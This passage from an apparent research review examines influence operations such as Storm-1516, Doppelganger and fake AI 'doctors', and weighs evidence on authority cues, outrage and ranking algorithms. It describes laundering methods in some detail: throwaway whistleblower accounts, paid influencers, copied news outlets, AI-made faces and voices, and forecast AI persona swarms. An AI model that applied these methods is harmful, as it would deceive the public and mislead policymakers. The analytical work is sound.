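In June, OpenAI reported that people it linked to a Chinese government contractor had used ChatGPT in a campaign about data centres. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that the campaign gained little traction, and quotes OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo as saying that the debate "existed already". It also cites a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40% supported them.

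It is not unusual for a large network to have a small audience. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% of these received no likes. A few did find an audience, and the most successful drew 31,303 engagements. DiResta adds that a platform's technical data may show where a network operates but not who runs it or whether a government directs it.

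X's announcement received 3.2 million views, so the network became much better known through its removal than through its posts. This could lead people to underestimate public opposition to data centres, if they conclude that it is mostly Chinese. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill argues that influence campaigns can succeed by changing what people talk about, because policymakers may mistake the talk for what the public believes. An exaggerated report of bots could also mislead policymakers, by causing them to ignore real voters.

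### Forecasts about swarms of AI personas

In 2026, researchers warned about AI swarms, groups of software personas that would each keep a consistent identity, write their own posts and adjust to people's replies with little human help. A swarm could in principle avoid two weaknesses of older networks, because its posts would not be identical and its accounts could build followers over months before promoting anything.

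These warnings are forecasts, and the available experiments test only parts of them. Dash and colleagues tested varied wording and found a small rise in perceived consensus but no reliable advantage over copying. They used a 2023 model to reword fixed messages, so their study cannot show what current models could achieve by holding conversations. The networks in the data-centre debate also used generative AI but failed to attract an audience. Attracting an audience may be harder for a swarm than writing well, since better writing does not help if the platform shows it to nobody.

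To test the forecast directly, researchers could build a simulated platform and randomly assign people to discussions with a coordinated swarm, a single AI persona or only human participants. They would need to ask participants what they believe and what they think others believe, then ask again some weeks later.

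## How campaigns use authority cues

Fake accounts can make a claim look popular or seem to come from a knowledgeable source. An authority cue is a sign of expertise or official standing attached to a message, such as a title, a badge or a news logo. Most people cannot check for themselves whether a vaccine is safe or a minister took a bribe, so relying on doctors and reporters is often sensible.

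Trusting a sign of authority works as long as most people who show it are entitled to it. In an invented example, 1% of accounts giving health advice belong to doctors, who all show their title, and 0.1% of the other accounts falsely claim one. About 91% of the accounts with a title are then genuine. If software makes faking so easy that 5% of the other accounts claim a title, only about 17% of those with a title are genuine, although the title looks the same to readers.

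### Five kinds of cue

| Cue | What the reader sees | What the reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed credentials | A title, a white coat or a profile that reads "journalist" | This person has the relevant knowledge |
| Copied news outlet | A familiar logo, layout or reporter's name | Professional editors checked the story |
| Platform badge | A check mark beside the account's name | The platform has confirmed who this is |
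| Staged witness | Someone on video describing what they saw | This person was there |
| Endorsement | An account with a large following shares the claim | Someone I trust thinks it is true |

Witnesses and influencers are not strictly authority cues. A witness needs no expertise, and people may follow influencers because they like or resemble them. Campaigns often combine several of these cues in one story.

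A forged news page or a video of an actor might not meet Ng's rule for authority triggers. The rule's low count is therefore poor evidence of how often campaigns use authority cues, and the lower engagement with bot tweets that met it may not extend to other methods.

### How Storm-1516 launders a story

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign active since at least August 2023. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes its method as narrative laundering, or planting an invented story and passing it through intermediaries until real users repeat it. Like money laundering, it has three stages. Placement is the first posting of the story, layering moves it to more credible sources, and integration is when trusted sources and ordinary users spread it.

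Their main example is a false claim that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, spent $1.1 million at Cartier on a visit to New York. It spread in the autumn of 2023:

1. On 30 September, a YouTube account with no other posts uploaded a video of a woman who said she had been an intern at Cartier. She briefly showed a receipt and said that Zelenska had had her fired.
2. On 2 October, a news site in Burkina Faso reported the story. Within hours, at least four other African sites had versions of it, all with the video as their only evidence.
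3. On 3 October, an X account called Woke Martin sent nearly a dozen replies about the story to right-leaning influencers. All 306 of its followers were new accounts with no activity.
4. On 4 October, one of those influencers posted a thread that gained almost 750,000 views. By the next day, more than three dozen Russian outlets had also run the story, and they gave a Nigerian newspaper, The Nation, as the source.

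The Nation had listed the article among its sponsored content, but people who followed a link from social media would not have seen that. An X post that credited The Nation received 10,000 reposts and more than a million views. Some American readers may have mistaken the outlet for the US magazine of the same name. On 7 October, the Italian site Open identified the "intern" as a student and salon manager in St Petersburg.

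Woke Martin had no real audience, so its replies could matter only if someone with an audience noticed them. The influencer's thread appeared a day after the replies, which is consistent with the influencer having noticed them but does not prove it.

The French government's defence and national security secretariat, SGDSN, published an analysis of 77 Storm-1516 operations in 2025. In 45 of them, the story first appeared on throwaway accounts, usually in the name of a supposed whistleblower. The analysts think operators recruited people to narrate or act in more than half of the operations, and they confirmed that at least half used foreign news outlets.

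Operators chose performers to fit the story. An Arabic speaker narrated a claim that Ukraine was recruiting Islamic State fighters, and a Spanish speaker narrated one about cocaine in Argentina. Many performances were still unconvincing, with amateurs reading from a script in strong Eastern European accents.

Some accounts built up a posting history before they posted anything false. "Jules Vincent", who claimed to be a freelance environmental journalist, shared posts about ecology for 12 days before releasing a video that accused President Zelenskyy of planning to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. In another case, a video quoted a surgeon, but investigators found no record of such a person. According to United24 Media, the surgeon's picture was a stock photo.

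Since early 2024, Storm-1516 has also used AI to generate voices and faces. In October 2024, a video showed a man accusing Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of assaulting him when he was a pupil. The man's name belonged to a real former student of the school where Walz had taught, and the operators had probably built the face from that student's photos.

### Paid and sympathetic influencers

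Operators sometimes pay people and outlets to share content with their audiences. SGDSN cites an X user who admitted receiving $100 to post a video about Haitians voting illegally in the United States. The news site The South African acknowledged taking about €620 from an intermediary for an article claiming that Germany would admit 1.9 million Kenyan workers.

Other influencers may believe what they share. *Ukraine* (Linvill and Warren, 2025) traces a video of men in Ukrainian uniforms burning a mannequin dressed as a Donald Trump supporter. A new account posted it on Discord, a chat platform, in late October 2024. The video then passed through a fake Telegram channel and the account of a Ukrainian separatist politician to a Russian state media page.

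After the US election, an influencer whom Linvill and Warren link to the campaign posted the video on X and got nearly 100,000 views. Another account posted it 26 minutes later and got 12.4 million views within about a day. Linvill and Warren argue that users trust influencers, and that using real people is cheaper than running fake personas and possibly more effective. One video that spread unusually well is weak evidence that real people are more effective, since an average video might have done no better than a bot's post.

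In November 2026, hackers published files from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer in Russia who ran fake news sites for the campaign. According to Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, the files confirm that a Russian think tank financed his work. They include proof of payment for the sites, sent in 2022 and 2023 by an associate whom earlier media reports placed in Russian military intelligence. Dougan denies any link to the Russian government.

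### Copies of real news outlets

Until mid-2025, Storm-1516 mostly invented its news outlets, giving some the names of defunct local papers. Since July 2025, it has repeatedly copied the names and logos of real outlets, according to Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*. They write for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

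In February 2026, a site with an address resembling that of the French outlet FranceSoir used forged emails to link President Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It credited the article to Victor Cousin, a reporter at the newspaper Le Parisien, who had not written it. The operators had already put his name on 91 fake articles to make the byline look credible, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*. The story had more than a million views by the time the site closed later that day, and Huet and colleagues eventually counted 20.4 million views across 38,000 posts on X.

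NewsGuard's figures suggest that copying real outlets did not bring Storm-1516 a larger audience per claim. In the first half of 2025, the campaign spread 12 false claims about France and Germany, which drew 97 million views. In the second half, after it turned to copying real outlets, 18 claims drew 147 million. The average was 8.1 million views per claim before the change and 8.2 million after it, so total views grew because there were more claims. The comparison is crude, because the campaign may not have copied an outlet for every later claim and a few widely viewed claims could dominate either average.

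Another Russian campaign, Doppelganger, relies heavily on copied media. The Record reports that it imitated The Guardian, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Italian news agency ANSA, and used lookalike web addresses to impersonate French sites. The team behind it includes Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff, according to Lyndell's *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (2026).

Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, makes videos that look like reports from outlets such as the BBC and CNN. It also publishes fake fact-checks and testimonials from supposed experts. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, found that the campaign's attempts to disrupt the French elections and the Paris Olympics in 2024 attracted little attention. The campaign published 57 videos about France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. Huet and colleagues note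 that these videos typically spread far less than Storm-1516's stories.

Both campaigns borrow trusted names, so that alone cannot explain Storm-1516's much wider reach, which more likely comes from its access to influencers with existing audiences.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly, one of the sites that carried the Cartier story, posed as a Washington news outlet. It listed 17 journalists, none of whom seem to have been real. It used the same photo of the writer Judy Batalion for the supposed author of its Cartier article and for another supposed journalist on the site.

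Most of the site's articles were ordinary news taken from elsewhere, which made the site look active and Storm-1516's invented stories look more respectable. Until September 2023, the operators copied these articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September, they used an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles instead. They accidentally left the model's notes on some pages, such as a remark that the text took a critical tone towards US support for the war.

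Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used this switch to study how AI affected the site. They collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before it. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the later output with the busier period before the slowdown to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as new staff or money.

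The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers estimated how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics and measured the spread with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article that concerns topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the text divides more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or by about 55%. This measures variety within articles, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole became more varied. More direct evidence is that the operators began to draw on mainstream English-language media and on translated Russian state media.

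To test whether quality suffered, Wack and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 880 American adults. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and randomly assigned participants to one period or the other. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the article's main argument and how credible they found the website.

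Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main argument. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings, rescaled to 0–1, differed by 0.012 (p = 0.513). The standard error is therefore about 0.018 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.05, so a large change in credibility in either direction is unlikely.

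The result means that the rewritten articles seemed as credible as the copied ones, which people had written for partisan or state outlets. Neither may have seemed very credible. The experiment did not vary the site's name or design, so it cannot show how much of the persuasion came from looking like a news outlet and how much from the arguments. To separate these effects, researchers would need to show the same article under a real newspaper's name, an invented one and no name at all.

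### Faked doctors on TikTok and Instagram

A white coat is one of the easiest authority cues to fake on video. Many of the fake experts that investigators have found on TikTok and Instagram are used to sell health products, and some copy a real person. In December 2025, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported finding hundreds of videos that altered real footage of doctors and academics to make them appear to recommend supplements. TikTok first said the videos broke no rule and later removed them (Boucher, 2025, *Investigation reveals AI deepfake doctors spreading misinformation and endorsing supplements*).

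Other accounts invent a doctor. Science Feedback, another fact-checking organisation, found such accounts on TikTok, most of which did not label their videos as AI-generated, although the platform requires it. For *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es counted Facebook accounts that offered AI-made health advice in English and Spanish. The Chinese outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) describes an earlier Maldita.es count on Instagram in *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* ("When AI miracle doctors flood social platforms", 2026).

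The marketing agency Hallam analysed 1,198 TikTok videos from the top results of searches such as "health tips" and "doctor advice". It found that AI had generated or altered about 40% of the popular health videos, and 84% of those that appeared for "health tips", according to IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026) ("British Medical Association: misleading 'AI doctors' pose a huge threat to public safety").

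| Who counted | What they found | Size of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, 2025 | Hundreds of altered videos of real experts | More than 365,000 views for one video of a professor |
| Science Feedback, 2026 | 18 TikTok accounts with AI-made doctors | Up to 14 million views for a video |
| Maldita.es, 2026 | 25 Instagram accounts with Meta's badge | More than 5 million followers and 389 million views |
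| Maldita.es, 2026 | 232 Facebook profiles and pages | 81.5 million followers |
| Hallam, 2026 | AI doctor and health videos at the top of TikTok searches | 2.5 million views on average |

The view count for the professor's video comes from *Factcheckers uncover deepfake doctors driving supplement sales across social platforms* on the aggregator Particle News, and the Science Feedback figures come from *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* in The Next Web.

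These numbers can overstate how many people were reached, because one person can follow many of the accounts and watch a video more than once, and some followers may be fake. Hallam chose the most popular results for each search, so its average is much higher than a typical video's. TikTok objected that the agency had a commercial interest and that the study did not reflect the platform accurately.

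There is some sign that viewers act on the advice. An AI-made Instagram persona called Sofía, with more than 240,000 followers, recommended putting onion slices on the feet to draw out toxins. The Paper reports that some commenters had already tried her remedies. Comments are weak evidence because an operator can write them too, but acting on advice goes further than liking a post. Sofía also sold an e-book at a supposed 48-hour half-price discount, although it had always cost €12.99.

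### What a paid badge shows

X now gives its blue check mark to paying subscribers. The symbol looks much the same as it did when Twitter used it to confirm who ran an account, so readers who learned the old meaning may still take it as proof of who is speaking.

The subscription also makes an account's posts more visible, so a badge can come with both a larger audience for a false claim and more trust from some readers. These effects are hard to separate from outside X. If posts from accounts with badges get more views, X's ranking system may be the cause even if no reader notices the check mark.

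The X account Johnny Midnight shows how authority cues can benefit a campaign. It published almost 60 of the more than 190 Storm-1516 stories that the news agency Bloomberg identified, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*. The account has more than 630,000 followers and has had a paid check mark since February 2024. Its owner is not publicly known. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then restored it a week later without comment.

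In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. One of its three reasons was that X's check mark misled users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. The law forbids platforms from misleading users into thinking that accounts have been verified, though it doesn't require platforms to verify them.

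Meta has also sold badges on Instagram and Facebook since 2023. One of the 25 Instagram accounts that Maldita.es found featured "Baba Matryona", an AI-made "Siberian village doctor" who promised to reverse high blood pressure and linked to a shop selling hydration powder. Her videos had more than six million views. The badge might lead a viewer to assume that Meta had confirmed she was a real person, or even a doctor.

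### Distrust of official experts

Authority cues could also backfire, as Ng suggested they did during the pandemic, because many people distrust governments, scientists and the news media. If such distrust were widespread on social media, campaigns might do better attacking experts than imitating them.

In *Anti-Establishment Sentiment on TikTok*, Xu, Hasell and Tomkins (2025) measured how often TikTok videos claim that institutions such as the government, banks or the health industry work against ordinary people. Human annotators labelled several hundred of 26,783 American videos from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to classify the rest.

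The model found anti-establishment sentiment in 45.1% of videos on conspiracy theories, 4.3% of those on finance and 1.3% of those on wellness. In a test, annotators found no such sentiment in about a third of the videos it flagged. As with bot detection, false alarms make up a larger share of what is flagged when the target is rare, so the true figure for wellness may be lower.

The researchers also created 48 automated accounts that scrolled through TikTok's main feed in late 2024. Only 0.48% of the 37,012 videos they collected expressed the sentiment. Each account followed six lifestyle accounts and six news channels, so this estimate does not describe the feed of someone who seeks out conspiracy theories.

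Videos that attacked institutions did not consistently get more engagement. In finance, wellness and conspiracy content, anti-establishment videos got fewer likes than other videos on the same topic. They got slightly more comments and shares in finance, more comments but far fewer shares in wellness, and fewer of both in conspiracy content. These averages don't account for creators' popularity, which may explain part of the pattern.

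People who distrust official experts may still rely on authority. Anti-establishment videos scored higher than others on a measure of confident, high-status language (62.1 compared with 56.3), which suggests that their creators present themselves as authorities. Readers also consider what they know about a source, so repeating a claim can backfire when the source seems unreliable.

Storm-1516's choices fit this pattern. FranceSoir, which it copied for the Epstein story, is an anti-establishment site that has repeatedly published false claims, according to Huet and colleagues. The campaign also imitated a far-right site, FdeSouche. Many of its witnesses are whistleblowers who accuse the powerful, which gives them inside knowledge without making them part of the establishment.

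The same authority cue can attract some readers and repel others. Suppose a government logo raises belief in a claim by 0.3 points on a six-point scale among the half of readers who trust the government, and lowers it by 0.3 points among the half who do not. An experiment that reported only the average would show no effect, even though the logo changed belief in both groups. To detect these opposing effects, researchers need to ask participants which sources they trust before showing them the claim.

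## How negative and emotional posts spread

Many of Storm-1516's invented stories accuse someone of corruption, assault or terrorism. A common explanation for this choice of subject is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more attention and weight than good news. The explanation has three steps:

1. An alarming post catches more people's attention than a calm one.
2. Some of those people click on it, reply to it or share it.
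3. This engagement leads the platform's ranking system to show the post to more people.

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a similar account, the motivation–attention–design model, which adds the desire to reinforce group identity as one motive for sharing moral and emotional posts.

Research on these steps often mixes three things that can have different effects.

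| Feature | What it means | Invented example | How researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | Bad news or unpleasant wording | "Hospital waits are getting worse" | Counts of negative words |
| Moral outrage | Anger and disgust at something that seems morally wrong | "Hospital bosses took bonuses while patients died" | Angry reactions, or software that detects outrage in replies |
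| Out-group hostility | Anger or contempt towards an opposing group | "That party's voters want patients to die" | Readers' judgements of whether the author is attacking the other side |

A post can have all three features or only one. News of an earthquake is negative but doesn't have to blame anyone, and a cheerful joke can be hostile to the other side.

### Negative headlines and clicks

The best evidence on the first two steps comes from Upworthy, an American website that helped pioneer clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, and the site showed them to visitors at random to see which got the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. A journal accepted the researchers' plan before they received the main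 data, so they could not adjust their hypotheses to fit the results.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average headline got 139 clicks per 10,000 views, so one more negative word would add about three. The difference would be noticeable for a site with hundreds of millions of views, but not for a bot with a few hundred followers.

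Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than individual words. An editor who wrote a more negative headline may also have made it more specific or dramatic, which may explain some of the extra clicks.

Headlines with more sad words got more clicks, while those with more fearful or joyful words got fewer. Headlines with moral words also got fewer clicks, and angry words made no clear difference. These results do not support the idea that any alarming headline attracts readers. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would both increase clicks. They suggest that these emotions matter more for sharing, which is public and lets people show others where they stand, than for clicking, which is private.

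### Moral and emotional words in tweets

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied how people shared 563,312 tweets about three disputed subjects in American politics. They called a word moral-emotional if it appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words, as "hate" did. They estimated how the number of retweets changed with each additional moral-emotional word, holding constant other features such as the author's follower count.

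| Subject | Tweets | Each moral-emotional word | Each negative one | Each positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | +19% | +19% | +9% (not significant) |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | +17% | −13% | +92% |
| Climate change | 413,611 | +24% | +31% | +3% (not significant) |

Retweets increased by an average of 20% per word. Because the increases multiply, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than a similar tweet with none.

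Negativity does not explain this pattern. Most of the online conversation about same-sex marriage was positive at the time, and tweets on the subject with negative moral-emotional words were retweeted less. Tweets with sad words were retweeted less on all three subjects, although sad words attracted clicks at Upworthy. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also increased retweets more among people who shared the politics of the tweet's author than among others, so an angry post may circulate mostly among people who already agree with it.

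### The dispute over moral contagion

Brady and colleagues called this effect moral contagion. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the result with the original data and then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of them, tweets about COVID-19 and tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The COVID-19 result disappeared when the researchers controlled for the same features as the original study.

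They then tested an absurd alternative, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In five of the six, it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did on its own. One possible explanation is that longer tweets contain more of these letters and attract more retweets for other reasons. The test shows how easily a large collection of tweets can produce a statistically significant but meaningless result.

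Burton and colleagues also reanalyzed their three largest collections of tweets, varying which features they held constant and which extremely popular tweets they left out. Depending on those choices, moral-emotional words appeared to increase sharing, reduce it or make no difference.

Later work supports a smaller effect than the original 20%. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication with 849,266 tweets, in which each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. The paper also combines 27 studies from five independent laboratories, with 4.8 million observations, and finds an average increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). At that rate, three moral-emotional words would be associated with about 40% more shares.

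A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it does not resolve Burton and colleagues' main objection that correlations in social media data can have other causes. The best evidence on this point comes from five preregistered experiments in Brady and Van Bavel's *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes*. Across 2,498 participants, adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages increased willingness to share them. This is evidence of a causal effect, though what people say they would share can differ from what they do share.

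Some of the disagreement may come from the word lists, which cannot recognise moral arguments that use ordinary words. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for moral content in the nine collections of tweets from the two earlier studies. Tweets with moral content spread more in seven of the nine, the exceptions being those about same-sex marriage and the Women's March. This suggests that the association is more consistent than Burton and colleagues found, but it does not show whether moral content causes the sharing.

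### Outrage and unreliable news

Outrage could help false stories spread if unreliable outlets provoke more of it, or if it increases sharing more for false stories than for true ones. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities on more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and 2020–2021. They classified links by the outlet's reliability, not the article's accuracy. They measured outrage by counting "angry" reactions on Facebook and using software to detect it in Twitter replies.

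Unreliable outlets provoked more outrage on both platforms. On Twitter, the odds that the replies to a link contained outrage were between 1.35 and 2.66 times as high for unreliable outlets as for trustworthy ones, depending on the set of tweets. Some comparisons used only articles or outlets linked to by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts and posted links to both trustworthy and unreliable sites. These comparisons are stricter tests because the agency presumably chose all its links to provoke people. Another comparison used links shared by the same users, so differences between audiences could not explain the result.

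Outrage was also associated with more sharing, for both trustworthy and unreliable outlets. On Facebook, the association was somewhat stronger for unreliable outlets. On Twitter, it was stronger for unreliable outlets in two sets of tweets and weaker in the third. The advantage of unreliable outlets therefore comes mainly from provoking outrage more often.

Facebook users were also more likely to share a link without opening it when the link drew more angry reactions. McLoughlin and colleagues think this is because outrage leads people to share for reasons other than accuracy, such as showing loyalty to a political group. They found a similar pattern for Facebook's other emotional reactions, so it may apply to emotion in general. If people share a story to express anger, a reminder to think about accuracy may do little to stop them.

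In an experiment, 730 Americans rated how likely they were to share 20 headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had found to be true or false. They were more willing to share headlines that had provoked outrage in earlier testing, whether true or false. The researchers used existing headlines, so the ones that provoked outrage may also have differed from the others in subject or importance.

### What ranking systems add

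In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted how likely a user was to engage with a tweet in each of ten ways, including retweeting it, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. Such a system will show more angry tweets if they get more replies, even without a rule that favours anger.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared algorithmic and chronological selections of tweets for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, outside the feed. Because each person rated both sets, people's choices of whom to follow could not explain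 the whole difference between the sets.

The table gives the difference in ratings between tweets the algorithm chose and recent tweets, in standard deviations. The last column shows how often a random tweet chosen by the algorithm would score higher than a random recent one if ratings followed a bell curve.

| What participants rated | Difference | Algorithm's tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
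| Anger that the author expressed | 0.47 | 63% |
| Anxiety that the author expressed | 0.23 | 56% |
| Sadness that the author expressed | 0.22 | 56% |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | 0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader's feelings towards their own side | 0.08 | 52% |

The algorithm amplified anger about twice as much as the other negative emotions. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it chose, and those tweets left them feeling slightly worse about their opponents. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each person said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more opinions they already held.

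The effect on feelings is small, and participants reported their feelings just after reading each tweet. The study therefore doesn't show whether a hundred such tweets would make people steadily more hostile or whether the feeling would pass within minutes. It covers Twitter's algorithm in early 2023, and X may rank posts differently now.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a field experiment that used a browser extension to intercept X's algorithmic "For You" feed. Each time X sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements, the extension passed their text to a server. A classifier picked out the political posts, and the server reordered the batch according to the participant's experimental group before the browser displayed it. The extension could also add survey questions to the feed.

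The reordering altered affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and towards the other. The method is important because it lets researchers randomise what people see on a real platform without the company's help. But it works only in Chrome and Edge, so it misses what people see in X's phone app. A change in feelings towards a party is also different from a change in belief about a particular claim. Neither this experiment nor Milli and colleagues' audit separated posts by bots from posts by people.

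These ranking effects can help a campaign only if somebody reacts to its posts first. For example, the suspended Chinese accounts that Linvill found had no engagement for an algorithm to amplify.

### The Catalan referendum

The best-known evidence that bots spread negative content comes from Catalonia's referendum on independence from Spain, held on 1 October 2017. In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 accounts between 22 September and 3 October. They concluded that bots had bombarded supporters of independence with violent content and worsened the conflict online.

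To find bots, the researchers trained a classifier on accounts that earlier researchers had labelled, using ten features of each account's public data. In tests, it caught 99% of bots and correctly recognised 88% of humans. It labelled nearly a third of the accounts in the Catalan debate as bots.

The bot count is too high if the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of humans, as the tests imply. If it flagged 32% of accounts, correcting for false alarms puts the share of bots at (0.32 − 0.12) / (0.99 − 0.12), or 23%, so about 70% of the flagged accounts would be bots. The true error rate may be higher than in the tests, as it was for Botometer. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied the same referendum with another classifier and labelled about four in ten accounts as bots.

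Stella and colleagues found that the bots posted 23.6% of all the tweets and 38.8% of the replies. They then examined a core of about 12,000 more strongly connected accounts, where one account had retweeted another and also replied to or mentioned it. This core split into two camps of about 6,300 accounts each, one that supported independence and one that the researchers called Constitutionalist. The classifier labelled 18% of the pro-independence accounts and 12% of the Constitutionalist accounts as bots.

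The case that bots inflamed the conflict has three parts:

- **Targets.** Bots interacted most with the people whom other humans also interacted with most. The correlation was 0.62, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the connections at random.
- **Tone.** In the independence camp, bots' interactions with humans were negative on average. In the other camp they were positive.
- **Associations.** Only bots posted the cluster of hashtags around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") in the independence camp.

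Each part has a less sinister explanation. Across the whole data set, 74% of the interactions from bots to humans were retweets, which pass a person's post on to the bot's own followers but send no new content to the post's author. If a popular politician's tweet attracts retweets from everybody, bots and humans will appear to have chosen the same target. Shuffling the connections rules out chance as an explanation for the match, but it doesn't rule out the ordinary appeal of popular accounts.

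The tone of the bots' interactions matched the tone among humans in each camp, so the bots may simply have repeated what people around them were posting. The mood also turned negative on the day of the vote, when there was real violence to report. People who read a sample of 2,413 tweets for the study found that bots had mainly promoted news headlines. This could still have exposed people to more alarming content, but a program that automatically shares news would have done the same even if no one intended to inflame people.

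The hashtags are stronger evidence that bots added something of their own. Their importance depends on how many people saw them, which cannot be determined from the tweets alone. The researchers also did not survey anyone, so they could not tell whether the tweets made readers angrier or changed their views. A study comparing similar users who had and had not seen the bots' posts would give better evidence of these effects.

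González-Bailón and De Domenico describe a smaller role for bots. They compared the referendum with the 2018 Yellow Vest protests in France and separated bots from verified accounts that behaved like bots, most of which belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures. These verified accounts made up less than 1% of all accounts but got far more retweets per account than unverified bots. Unverified bots got a little more attention than ordinary people. Negative tweets got slightly more retweets than positive ones. The researchers stress that their data cannot show any effect on opinions.

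Ng's vaccine tweets also suggest a small effect, since bots used far more negative words than people for little extra engagement.

### Images and video

Word counts miss much of what makes a video emotional, such as a frightened face, a shaking voice or footage of an explosion. Brady and colleagues' 2017 study found that moral-emotional words were associated with a larger increase in retweets when a tweet about climate change included an image or video. But a variable that records only whether a tweet has a picture does not distinguish a photo of a burning forest from a chart.

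TikTok also measures interest differently from Twitter. According to a 2021 report that Milli and colleagues cite, it ranked videos partly by how long each user was expected to watch and how likely they were to like or comment. A viewer who watches a shocking clip to the end may therefore help it spread without sharing it or approving of it. Operators could benefit from this, but an increase in retweets per word is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

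McLoughlin and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to TikTok. Xu, Hasell and Tomkins found that attacking institutions did not reliably bring more engagement to the TikTok videos they studied, which gives the warning some support. The Upworthy, Facebook and Twitter results are also a weak guide to Instagram, where the message is often in the picture and the caption may be neutral.

### Whether emotion makes claims more believable

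McLoughlin and colleagues also tested whether outrage affects belief. In a second experiment, 745 people rated how accurate headlines were instead of how willing they were to share them. They did not rate outrageous headlines as significantly more accurate than others, whether the headlines were true or false.

Outrage also had no significant effect on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but the estimate was imprecise. True and false headlines differed by 0.65 points in average rating, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of outrage on that gap ran from −0.38 to 0.68, so outrage could have halved the gap or doubled it. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that outrage makes people more willing to share a headline, but weak evidence that it leaves belief unchanged.

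An effect is plausible in either direction. McLoughlin and colleagues cite research in which people saw those who express outrage as more trustworthy, which might help an angry fake account. They also cite research in which emotional reactions to headlines made people better at spotting false ones. A shocking claim may prompt some readers to check it.

Angry posts may have a clearer effect on what people believe about one another. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people overestimate how outraged others are when they post, especially if they spend a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In preregistered experiments, this mistake led people to overestimate how outraged the whole group was, and to think that political groups were more extreme and more hostile to each other than they were. A fake account that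 posts angry messages could add to this impression even if nobody believes its claims, although the experiments did not test fake accounts.

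## How fake accounts pose as members of a group

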